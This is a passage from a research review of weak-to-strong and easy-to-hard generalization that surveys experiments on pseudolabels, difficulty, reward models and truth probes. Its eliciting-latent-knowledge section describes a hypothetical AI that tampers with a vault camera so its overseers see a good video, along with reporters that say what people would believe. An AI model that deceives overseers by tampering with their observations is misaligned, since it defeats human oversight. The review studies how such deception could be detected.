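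These experiments don't isolate the effect of learning the hard cue, because raising the share of overlap inputs also makes the labels more accurate. The added overlap inputs replace some hard-only inputs, which have the least reliable labels. On PAWS, hard-only inputs make up 58% of the inputs without overlap. More accurate labels could improve the student even if it learned no hard cue.

A simulation separates the two effects better. The researchers trained the student only on overlap inputs, adding five at a time. The student's largest gains over the teacher were on hard-only test inputs, where the teacher was guessing. With very few overlap inputs, the student did worse than the teacher even on easy-only inputs. Training on more easy-only inputs instead did not improve accuracy on hard-only inputs, even though the easy-only labels were mostly correct. Training on more hard-only inputs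 did not help either.

Errors in detecting overlap inputs also matter. When hard-only inputs replaced some of the overlap inputs, the student needed many more examples. Substituting easy-only inputs did little harm at first, but once easy-only inputs made up 30% or more, the student relied too heavily on the easy cue.

Because detecting overlap needs no new true labels, it can guide data collection. Shin and colleagues split each language dataset into one source with 90% estimated overlap and one with 10%. Their algorithm sampled from both and gradually drew more from the source that seemed to have more overlap. On some datasets, including the Amazon reviews, this produced better students than random sampling. Shin and colleagues don't expect the method to help where overlap is rare or hard to detect.

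### The share of overlap matters as well as the number

Oh and colleagues derive how much data their small network needs. When data is scarce enough that the student memorizes noise, its success depends on

n × p²,

where n is the number of training inputs and p is the share with both signals. Above a threshold set by the noise and the strength of the hard signal, the student learns the hard signal. Below a similar threshold, its total error is at least 12% of the share of hard-only inputs.

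n × p² is the number of overlap inputs (n × p) multiplied by the overlap density (p). If the density halves, n has to quadruple to keep n × p² the same, so the student needs twice as many overlap inputs. The evidence for the hard signal grows with n × p, but the student also memorizes noise from all n inputs, and the effect of that noise grows with √n. So in this setting, 300 overlap inputs help the student less in a larger dataset.

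In a simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The teacher was 85.1% accurate, close to its limit of 85%. A student trained on 75 of the teacher's labels did about as well as the teacher, and one trained on 2,000 did better. Inputs with both signals did not outnumber those with only hard ones, so the theorem's requirement that they do may be stricter than necessary.

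A test on modified images of handwritten digits gave weaker evidence. Each image showed two digits, and the researchers made the digits 4 to 9 very dark to serve as hard cues. With 500 training images, the student was 84.6% accurate and its teacher 86.1%. With 1,000 images, the student was 88.3% accurate and the teacher 85.9%, but with 2,500 the student's lead was only 0.7 percentage points. Only the lead at 1,000 images was larger than the standard deviation of the student's accuracy across five runs.

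### Discarding doubtful labels

A trainer can also make a teacher that labels everything abstain on some inputs. In the 1,000-input example with 50 overlap inputs, moving the 200 hard-only inputs from S to T leaves 800 inputs in S and raises the accuracy of their labels from 82% to 90%. The hard cue then matches 45 of the 50 pseudolabels it occurs with (90%), while an irrelevant pattern that occurs in 200 of the remaining inputs would match only about 62% of its pseudolabels by chance. The student can now find the cue and apply it to the 200 inputs moved to T.

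The result depends on which labels a filter removes. If it also discarded 40 of the 50 overlap inputs, the hard cue would nearly disappear from the training set. Label accuracy on S would not show this, because the remaining labels would be just as accurate.

*Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) studies this trade-off for teachers made of rules. Its method trains the student only on covered inputs whose pseudolabels agree with those of similar inputs.

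In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) measured a similar choice with teachers that labeled images from camera locations, hospitals or time periods they had not been trained on. The table gives average accuracy over three datasets.

| Training labels for the student | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One teacher, all inputs | 46.8 |
| Average of several teachers, all inputs | 49.8 |
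| Only inputs on which all teachers agree | 50.1 |
| Agreed inputs first, then all inputs | 50.5 |
| The same, with a learned weight for each teacher | 52.0 |

Dropping the disputed inputs raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the cleaner labels barely made up for the lost coverage. Starting with the agreed inputs and adding the disputed ones later worked slightly better than dropping them. The same student averaged about 84% with true labels. The teachers' agreement is a limited guide to whether a label is correct, because they differed only in their random seeds and could share mistakes.

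*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces doubtful labels instead of dropping them. The large student model learns to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it puts the probability above 80%, its own answer becomes the training label. Otherwise, the training label is 90% the teacher's label and 10% an average over similar questions. The next table shows the results with GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter model as the student.

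| Accuracy (%) | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, all labels from the teacher | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Student, true labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

With a stronger teacher, the selective method beat using all the teacher's labels by about 2.5 points on each dataset. Removing the selection step in that setting lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The method also needs true labels for another set of questions to train the model to predict when its answers are correct. Because the replacement labels are the student's own answers, they can reinforce what it has already learned but can't correct its confident mistakes.

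### A more accurate teacher can be a worse one

A teacher's easy cue can also become unreliable. When Jeon and colleagues moved teachers from ordinary photographs to 19 kinds of corrupted ones, the student was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of them. One possible reason is that corruption makes the easy cue unreliable, which would make the labels on overlap inputs less accurate. The experiment did not test this.

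Even on familiar inputs, what a student learns depends on which inputs its teacher mislabels, not just how many. Suppose 20 of the 300 overlap inputs contain a rare hard cue. One teacher makes 30 mistakes scattered over all 300, about two of them on those 20. Another mislabels only the 20 inputs with the rare cue. The second teacher is more accurate, but its student learns the rare cue backwards and gets every hard-only input with that cue wrong.

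The same problem arises when a trainer combines several teachers. For the linear students described earlier, Li and Cai prove that weighting teachers by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, relative to the lowest error the student's representation allows. In one simulated group of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors had structure and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions.

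Unlabeled data can't determine the best weights for m teachers in general, but the missing information consists of at most m − 1 numbers, however complex the student's representation is. With n randomly chosen true labels, the expected loss from imperfect weights is at most on the order of (m − 1)/n, so doubling the number of labels halves this limit.

The labels have to come from the right inputs, though. If a type of input makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A larger sample doesn't help if nobody can label that type. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic.

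### A cue that never appears beside an easy one

Suppose some critics call a film "a brave choice" and mean it as an insult, but never in a review that contains "horrible" or "incredible". The two-word rule abstains on all of these reviews, so its pseudolabels would be the same if the phrase were sincere praise. A teacher that guessed on these reviews would also provide no evidence of what the phrase means, because about half of its labels would be positive under either meaning. A larger student or more reviews of the same kind would not change this.

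A chain of cues could help. If "a brave choice" sometimes appears in the same review as "tedious", a student that has learned "tedious" can label those reviews, and a second student trained on them could learn "a brave choice". This is Yarowsky's bootstrapping, and a mistake about "tedious" would carry over to the new phrase. Shin and colleagues leave several levels of difficulty to future work.

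The overall overlap density doesn't show whether every hard cue appears with an easy one. A dataset can have 77% overlap because one hard cue often appears beside an easy one, while another hard cue never does. The student may already have learned what "a brave choice" means in pretraining, and such knowledge can raise its accuracy in tests where it is trained on easy tasks and evaluated on hard ones.

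## Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones, 2024 to 2026

People can often label easy tasks but not hard ones. For example, a person who can mark grade-school science questions may be unable to mark college ones. Here the easy tasks make up S and the hard tasks make up T. A student shows *easy-to-hard generalization* when it trains with labels for easy tasks only and then performs well on hard ones. Researchers have labels for the hard tasks in their experiments, but use them only to score the student.

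A pretrained language model can beat guessing on T before it trains on any labels. For example, Llama-2-70B, given no examples, correctly answered 86% of the grade-school science questions in the ARC dataset, where guessing gives 25%. The right baseline for such a student is therefore its own accuracy without the easy labels.

### Easy examples that nearly match hard ones

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used ARC and three other datasets: high-school and college science and math questions from the MMLU exam collection, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining facts) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). They sorted the questions by seven measures of hardness. Six are human measures: grade level, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning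 steps. The seventh is how poorly models of about 7 billion parameters predict the answer.

The main experiments put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70B. Others trained the model, or a simple classifier on top of it, with 160 examples. Each result is a share of the gain that hard examples would have brought:

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

The comparison uses a model's accuracy on hard test questions with easy examples, hard examples and no examples. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 57% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 70% of the gain from hard ones.

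| Dataset and measure of hardness | Share recovered (%), with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | 96 ± 10 |
| ARC, expert rating | 98 ± 36 |
| ARC, kind of thinking | 100 ± 20 |
| MMLU, high school or college | 97 ± 59 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 72 ± 93 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 79 ± 60 |

All six estimates lie between 70% and 100%, but only the ARC figures are at all precise. The interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well above 100%. The estimates are imprecise partly because the gain in the denominator can be small. On MMLU, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy on all questions only from 48% to 57%.

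The share of the gain recovered fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy data can still be the better choice if the labels on hard data are less reliable. In a test on MMLU, a classifier did better on hard questions after training on easy data with 10% wrong labels than after training on hard data with 20% wrong labels.

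### Scoring answers to hard problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and gave the student only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They used the easy levels to train *generators*, which write solutions, and *evaluators* (or reward models), which score each step.

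The evaluator can improve the generator's answers by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer. Suppose the generator solves a problem ten times. Three solutions reach the correct answer of 12, four reach 15, and the other three each reach a different answer. A majority vote picks 15. If the evaluator scores each correct solution 0.6 and each wrong one 0.3, 12 beats 15 by 1.8 to 1.2. This works only if some of the generator's solutions are right.

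With generators and evaluators of 34 billion parameters, weighted voting over 1,024 solutions reached 52.5% accuracy on 500 test problems from all difficulty levels. Plain majority voting over 256 solutions from generators of the same size trained on easy problems reached 43% to 46%. The advantage of weighted voting was larger on the harder problems. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators carry over to hard problems better than generators do.

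Their explanation is that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and that a long solution can be checked step by step. A level 5 problem may need an idea that no easy problem contains, but many of its steps, such as factoring an expression, also occur at level 2. So most of the steps in a problem from T can have close neighbors in S. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

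Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded solutions more likely. The next table shows one series of results for a 7-billion-parameter generator.

| Accuracy (%) | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers to easy problems | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
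| Or rewarded on all problems, using the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The final accuracy of 34.0% beat the previous best reinforcement learning result, 33.0%, which had used training data from every level. But accuracy rose by 9.7 points on the easy levels and by only 1.1 points on the hard ones, a gain of three problems out of roughly 260. A different training algorithm also reached 34.0% with easy problems alone, and fell to 29.2% when hard problems were added. The voting results are therefore better evidence of transfer to hard problems than the reinforcement learning results.

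An evaluator trained on introductory programming problems helped on harder ones. Using it to choose the best of 16 programs solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% for the generator's single most likely program. At competition level, the evaluator's choices solved three out of 100 problems, and the generator's most likely programs solved one.

### Difficulty as thousands of models see it

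The difficulty levels in these studies mostly reflect what people find hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead measured difficulty for language models, using item response theory. This method, which test designers use for school exams, estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 50% if the test taker's ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

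Kordi and colleagues took 4,354 to 5,870 language models per dataset as test takers, using answers that were already public. They sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest, then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Gains were largest in neighboring bins and shrank with distance. In distant bins, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest bin improved on other easy bins, but the gains disappeared by the middle of the difficulty scale. Training on hard bins did not reliably help on easy ones either, and on a set of reasoning puzzles it made models worse at the easy puzzles. GSM8K was a partial exception, with moderate transfer for the Qwen models but little for the Llama models. On ARC, fine-tuning on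 any bin barely changed accuracy.

Difficulty for humans and difficulty for models had little in common. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between model difficulty and answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH. The hardest bin for models includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Two models of about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. The easiest bin includes an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do.

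Human difficulty determines which tasks end up in T, because people label what they can, but model difficulty better predicts whether a student will succeed on those tasks. The hardest bins may also contain more questions for which the similarity structure shared by most models is misleading, which would make them an especially severe test of coverage expansion.

### Training on the hardest examples

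Some results seem to favor training on hard tasks instead. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested which 10% of a training set is most useful for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They ranked problems by how often the model solved them before training. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

| Model | Easiest 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
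|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem half the time gets a mix of right and wrong answers 99% of the time. At a success rate of 95% this falls to 34%, and at 99% to 8%. For Qwen3-4B, only 4% of training steps on the easiest problems had mixed outcomes, compared with 34% on the hardest. Llama-3.1-8B started weaker, so even its easiest problems gave mixed outcomes 21% of the time, and the choice of problems mattered much less.

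A success rate of 1% also gives a mixed group only 8% of the time. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a version of this for a small artificial task. The input lists the links of two chains in any order and gives a starting point, and the model must name the end of the chain containing that point. The model gets a reward only for a correct final answer. If enough training inputs start near the end of a chain, a one-layer transformer learns to follow one link at a time, which also works from starting points farther from the end than any in training. Without such easy inputs, it learns essentially nothing as chains get longer, even after exponentially many training steps.

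Pikus and colleagues gave the model correct answers to the hard problems, so their result is about which labels to collect when hard labels are available. They also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder contest problems. Given eight attempts at each, it solved five before training and six after training on the hardest examples.

Work from 2026 also finds drawbacks to training only on easy or only on hard problems. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on hard problems alone helped a model solve problems it had never solved before, but the model gradually forgot how to solve easy ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies student models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. Students trained only on very easy or only on very hard math generally did worse than those trained on a mixture.

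### Which disagreements the designs explain

| Study | Hard for whom | Training | Baseline | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | People (six measures), small models (one) | Eight or ten examples in the prompt, or 160 for training | The model without examples, and with hard ones | Third grade to college |
| Sun and colleagues | People | Fine-tuning, then an evaluator | Majority voting, and training on all levels | Levels 1–3 to levels 4–5 |
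| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of models | Fine-tuning on a tenth of a dataset | The model before fine-tuning | Easiest tenth to hardest tenth |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model being trained | Reinforcement learning with true answers | The model before training, and other selections | Grade-school math to contest math |

Much of the conflict between Hase's and Kordi's results comes from how each group measured success. Suppose a model scores 90.0% with no training and 90.2% after training on either easy or hard data. Easy data recovers 100% of the gain from hard data, but that gain is only 0.2 points. Hase and colleagues would report this as complete success, while Kordi and colleagues would report almost no transfer.

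The starting models also differed. Llama-2-70B was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so a few examples could help it just by showing it what to do. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, which had less to gain in this way.

How a study measures difficulty also matters. Human and model difficulty are nearly unrelated, so a set of questions that people find easy includes many that models find hard, and training on it covers a wide range of model difficulty. On MATH, Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems, so even their easiest bin would count as hard for Sun and colleagues.

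Neither the human scale nor the use of prompts can fully explain the remaining disagreement. Hase and colleagues found that easy data also recovered a high share of the gain under their model-based measure, and on three datasets when they fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) suggests that the training method also matters. Training on easy planning problems improved results on hard ones under every method tested except plain fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. Fine-tuning the same base model and its instruction-trained version on both kinds of bins would show how much each factor contributes.

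The two groups agree that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test tasks grows. The hard questions in these benchmarks also mostly lack deliberate traps, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that easy-to-hard methods perform worse when a feature other than the truth stands out.

### What pretraining already covered

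As in weak-to-strong generalization, the easy labels may only bring out, or *elicit*, an ability that the model already had from pretraining. The clearest sign is that a model can improve greatly with too few examples to plausibly teach it arithmetic. Llama-2-70B solved 4.8% of the GSM8K problems when Hase and colleagues asked it to think step by step, and 56.2% when the prompt contained eight worked examples.

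Hase and colleagues favor this reading and do not claim to have taught the models entirely new skills. But they argue that the examples did more than show the format of an answer. When they used trivially simple questions in the same format, accuracy on hard questions still depended on which examples the prompt contained. They could not rule out that the pretraining data included some test questions with their answers.

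Repeated attempts give a partial check on whether training has added new solutions. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem that it solves 1% of the time has a 72% chance of being solved within 128 attempts. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@128 unchanged, it has probably made existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes evidence that pass@k often falls after reinforcement learning on standard problems but rises substantially in some artificial tasks.

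*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning made some of them solvable, but in the same training run the model lost the ability to solve other problems that it could solve at first. However, 256 failures do not prove that an ability is absent. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

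Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by controlling the pretraining data. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. After pretraining, the models could solve almost no problems with 15 to 20 operations, even in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, on the problems with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems within the pretraining range made the models more reliable on those problems but did not raise pass@128.

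This is real transfer from easier problems to harder ones, but it depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. When problems from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning that included the second setting failed there. When they made up 1%, all of the simplest kind, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model sometimes solves and choosing harder ones as it improves. This resembles gradual self-training, except that someone has to supply a correct answer at every stage.

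### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A useful control for an existing model is to train one copy on easy physics questions and another on easy history questions in the same format, then test both on hard physics questions. If both copies improve equally, the physics labels contributed nothing specific to physics. If the copy trained on physics improves more, the labels may still have only elicited what the model already knew about physics.

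An invented rule gives a sharper test, because the pretraining data cannot contain it. Suppose two copies of a model are trained on short expressions, one with labels that follow the rule a ★ b = 2a + b and the other with labels that follow a ★ b = a + 2b. The longer expression (1 ★ 3) ★ 2 equals 12 under the first rule and 11 under the second. If each copy gives the answer its own rule implies, the easy labels have determined its behavior on inputs without labels.

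The skill of working through a long expression could still come from pretraining. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with two models trained from scratch, one on ordinary arithmetic expressions of every length and the other only on short ones. If only the first model can apply the new rule to long expressions, it learned the rule from the labels and the skill of applying it repeatedly from pretraining. If both can, that skill also carried over from short expressions to long ones.

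## Models that follow a feature other than the truth, 2021 to 2026

When people label easy tasks correctly, their labels fit at least two rules: giving the true answer and giving the answer a person would believe. These rules differ only on tasks that people misjudge. If people label only what they can judge, all the tasks they misjudge are in T.

### The facts, or what a person would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may look good because the actions protect the diamond or because they tamper with the camera. To predict the video after tampering, the system must represent the tampering internally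 in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on scenarios they understand. It might become a *direct translator*, which turns what the system has worked out into an answer, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

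| Is the diamond still there? | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, video shows it (S) | yes | yes | yes |
| Thief visibly takes it (S) | no | no | no |
| Thief takes it, altered video shows it in place (T) | none | no | yes |

Both reporters fit the training labels equally well. Training on examples of tampering obvious enough for people to label does not distinguish them, because the human simulator gets those examples right too. In terms of expansion, the human simulator treats scenarios that look alike to a person as neighbors, and separation fails between S and T.

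Labeling mistakes make training favor a human simulator over a direct translator even more. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training scenarios, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

Christiano and colleagues reject any training strategy for which they can describe a possible failure, however unlikely, so their argument doesn't estimate how often training would produce the human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the system has already inferred what is happening. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals for favoring the direct translator, such as rewarding the reporter when its answers help another model with some task. A simpler idea, rewarding answers that are hard to predict, fails because random answers would earn the reward.

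### Reward models that prefer familiar text

Experiments can show which rule a language model tends to learn. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied reward models, which score how well a response follows an instruction. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B on pairs of good and bad responses from one dataset and tested whether the model scored the better response higher in another. They used 69 combinations of training and test data. Some paired very different datasets, and others used test data designed to expose a particular wrong rule.

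Training often transferred well to very different data. After training on Python problems, the model's accuracy on US history was 87% of what it could reach by training on history. Results were much more mixed on the tests for wrong rules. The table gives some examples, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy of choosing the more probable response (%) | Accuracy after training on the test task (%) |
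|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59 | 41 | 94 |
| Python problems | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42 | 18 | 95 |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful response | 12 | 14 | 100 |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13 | 37 | 100 |
| Pattern puzzles | Prompts that tempt a model to agree with the user | 94 | 52 | 97 |

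The second-to-last column is a baseline with no fine-tuning, which picks whichever response the pretrained model assigns a higher probability as text. The baseline's accuracy predicted transfer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy across all 69 combinations. The accuracy the model could reach by training on the test task had almost no correlation with the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The fine-tuned model chose the same response as the baseline on 70% of test examples and the correct response on 66%, so its choices matched what sounds like internet text slightly more often than they matched the instructions.

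One explanation is that the model learned to use probability as a cue, because good responses in the training data were usually the more probable ones. If so, the model should have shared more of the baseline's mistakes when probability had been a better cue in training, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in pretraining data, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, are more *salient*, meaning the model picks them up more easily. They call their evidence for this weak. The correlation of 0.7 also disappeared when they trained on datasets in which the more probable response was usually wrong.

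Clymer and colleagues found that replacing six of 650 training examples with examples from the test data completely changed how the model generalized on most of the combinations they tried this on. One exception was a model trained on data in which the better response was always the shorter one. It kept preferring short responses even when 10% of its training examples contradicted that rule.

Larger models transferred better to very different data, but on average they did no better on the tests for wrong rules. On 15 difficult combinations, a method that reads the model's internal activations closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and training on the test task, compared with a twelfth for fine-tuning. The activation-based method was still close to chance or worse on six of them. Clymer and colleagues chose these 15 partly because fine-tuned models did poorly on them, so they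 do not represent typical tasks.

### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is not

A model that gives a false answer may still represent the true one internally. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning models to judge statements as one of two characters. The models judge correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob thinks the first digit of every sum should be one higher, so he accepts 3 + 29 = 42. A later version of the study used 12 datasets, including one of product reviews, where Bob judges a review by whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

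Mallen and Belrose then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. A probe trained on Alice's statements can fit them by detecting either whether a statement is true or what the model is about to answer. Testing the probe on Bob's statements shows which it detects. In the hardest test, they trained the probe only on Alice's easy sums and tested it on Bob's hard sums, in which each number has at least four digits.

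One of the probes needs almost no labels. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) appends "true" and then "false" to each statement, and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions probabilities p and p′ with a low value of

(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)².

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to one, and the second is small if either probability is close to zero. The second term is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

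The next table gives accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are for addition, averaged over 24 fine-tuned models.

| Probe | Trained on | AUROC on Bob's hard sums |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average true and false statement | Alice's easy sums | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy sums | 0.74 |
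| CCS | Alice's easy sums | 0.71 |
| CCS | All sums, Alice's and Bob's | 0.53 |

On hard sums, the best probe came fairly close to the 0.89 that the models scored when answering as Alice. Across the 12 datasets, the best probe scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's. This is good evidence that truth can be the feature that transfers, even to harder questions where the model's own answers are false.

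Probes on the middle layers of a network usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and Belrose therefore chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of data used for training. This method requires no labels for Bob's statements. Recovery was also better in more capable models. Performance on Alice's easy statements was a good predictor of performance on Bob's hard ones for CCS, but a much poorer one for probes trained with labels.

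CCS needs no labels, so it could train on every sum, but when it did, it was barely better than guessing. For one model in the later version, CCS recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt format and none of it with a mixture of formats.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on recurrent networks instead of transformers. Probes trained on Alice's easy examples again reached an AUROC above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones.

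However, the models learned Bob's mistakes during brief fine-tuning, whereas human misconceptions occur throughout pretraining text. A probe trained on human labels might therefore pick up human beliefs more easily than these probes picked up Bob's.

### Three harder tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that most earlier tests were too favorable because their datasets had no feature more salient than truth, contained about as many true statements as false ones, and asked only questions with a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages and gave each method some labeled easy examples, some unlabeled hard ones, or both.

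One easy-to-hard probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The unsupervised methods used only hard examples:

- CCS.
- A probe that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the "true" and "false" versions of each statement differ most variably.
- Bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, receives those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again.

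Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first adds the CCS loss on hard examples to an ordinary loss on easy ones. The second is an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or PCA components, in the hope that at least one tracks the truth. The ensemble weights its probes by their agreement with each other or by their accuracy on the easy examples. With accuracy weighting, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy examples gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

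**A more salient feature.** The first dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem and asks which is better. In one version, the prompt adds that a professor agrees with one of the two, chosen at random. This addition lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2.

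CCS can make this mistake because a probe that detects agreement with the professor can reach the same loss as one that detects truth, by giving probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two versions of every claim. The result therefore depends on which feature the search finds first.

Two other datasets use real text. In one, the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, and every method except the PCA ensembles gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. In the other, the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, and the PCA ensembles and every other method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the comment's toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better.

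Training sets for detecting rare misbehavior are unbalanced because most examples are harmless. This is a problem for CCS and PCA, which first subtract the average activation of the "true" versions from each "true" version, and do the same for the "false" versions. If every claim in the training set is correct, the "true" version is always right, so subtracting the averages also removes the information about truth.

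In a simplified case where truth is a single direction with two values, its variance in a dataset with a share p of correct claims is

4p(1 − p)

times its variance in a balanced dataset. At p = 99%, this is only 4%. PCA picks the direction with the most variance, so a balanced rival feature one fifth as strong as truth would already tie with it.

The math results only partly fit this argument. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but they did at least as well as with balanced data when every solution was incorrect. Both cases should be equally bad according to the formula, so the activations must contain more than a single two-valued direction for truth.

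A more realistic task was to distinguish harmless sequences of ten computer commands from sequences that download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained only on number comparisons was unaffected by the imbalance and reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. This is evidence of transfer, since comparing numbers has almost nothing to do with malware. But on the 8-billion-parameter version it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach on that model with balanced data.

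**Questions with no definite answer.** The last dataset mixes solutions to math problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method gives the math solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measure this by

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the math scores / variance of all scores,

with equal numbers of each kind. The value approaches 100% if the opinions all get the same middling score, and is 50% if both kinds have the same distribution of scores. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two kinds have the same average score, 60% means that the scores for opinions have two thirds of the variance of those for math.

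According to Canavan and colleagues, some unsupervised methods learned to distinguish math from politics, while bootstrapped prompting labeled all the politically liberal answers correct. A probe trained with true labels for the math and a 50% target for the opinions did separate the two as intended. The model's activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the other methods did not find it.

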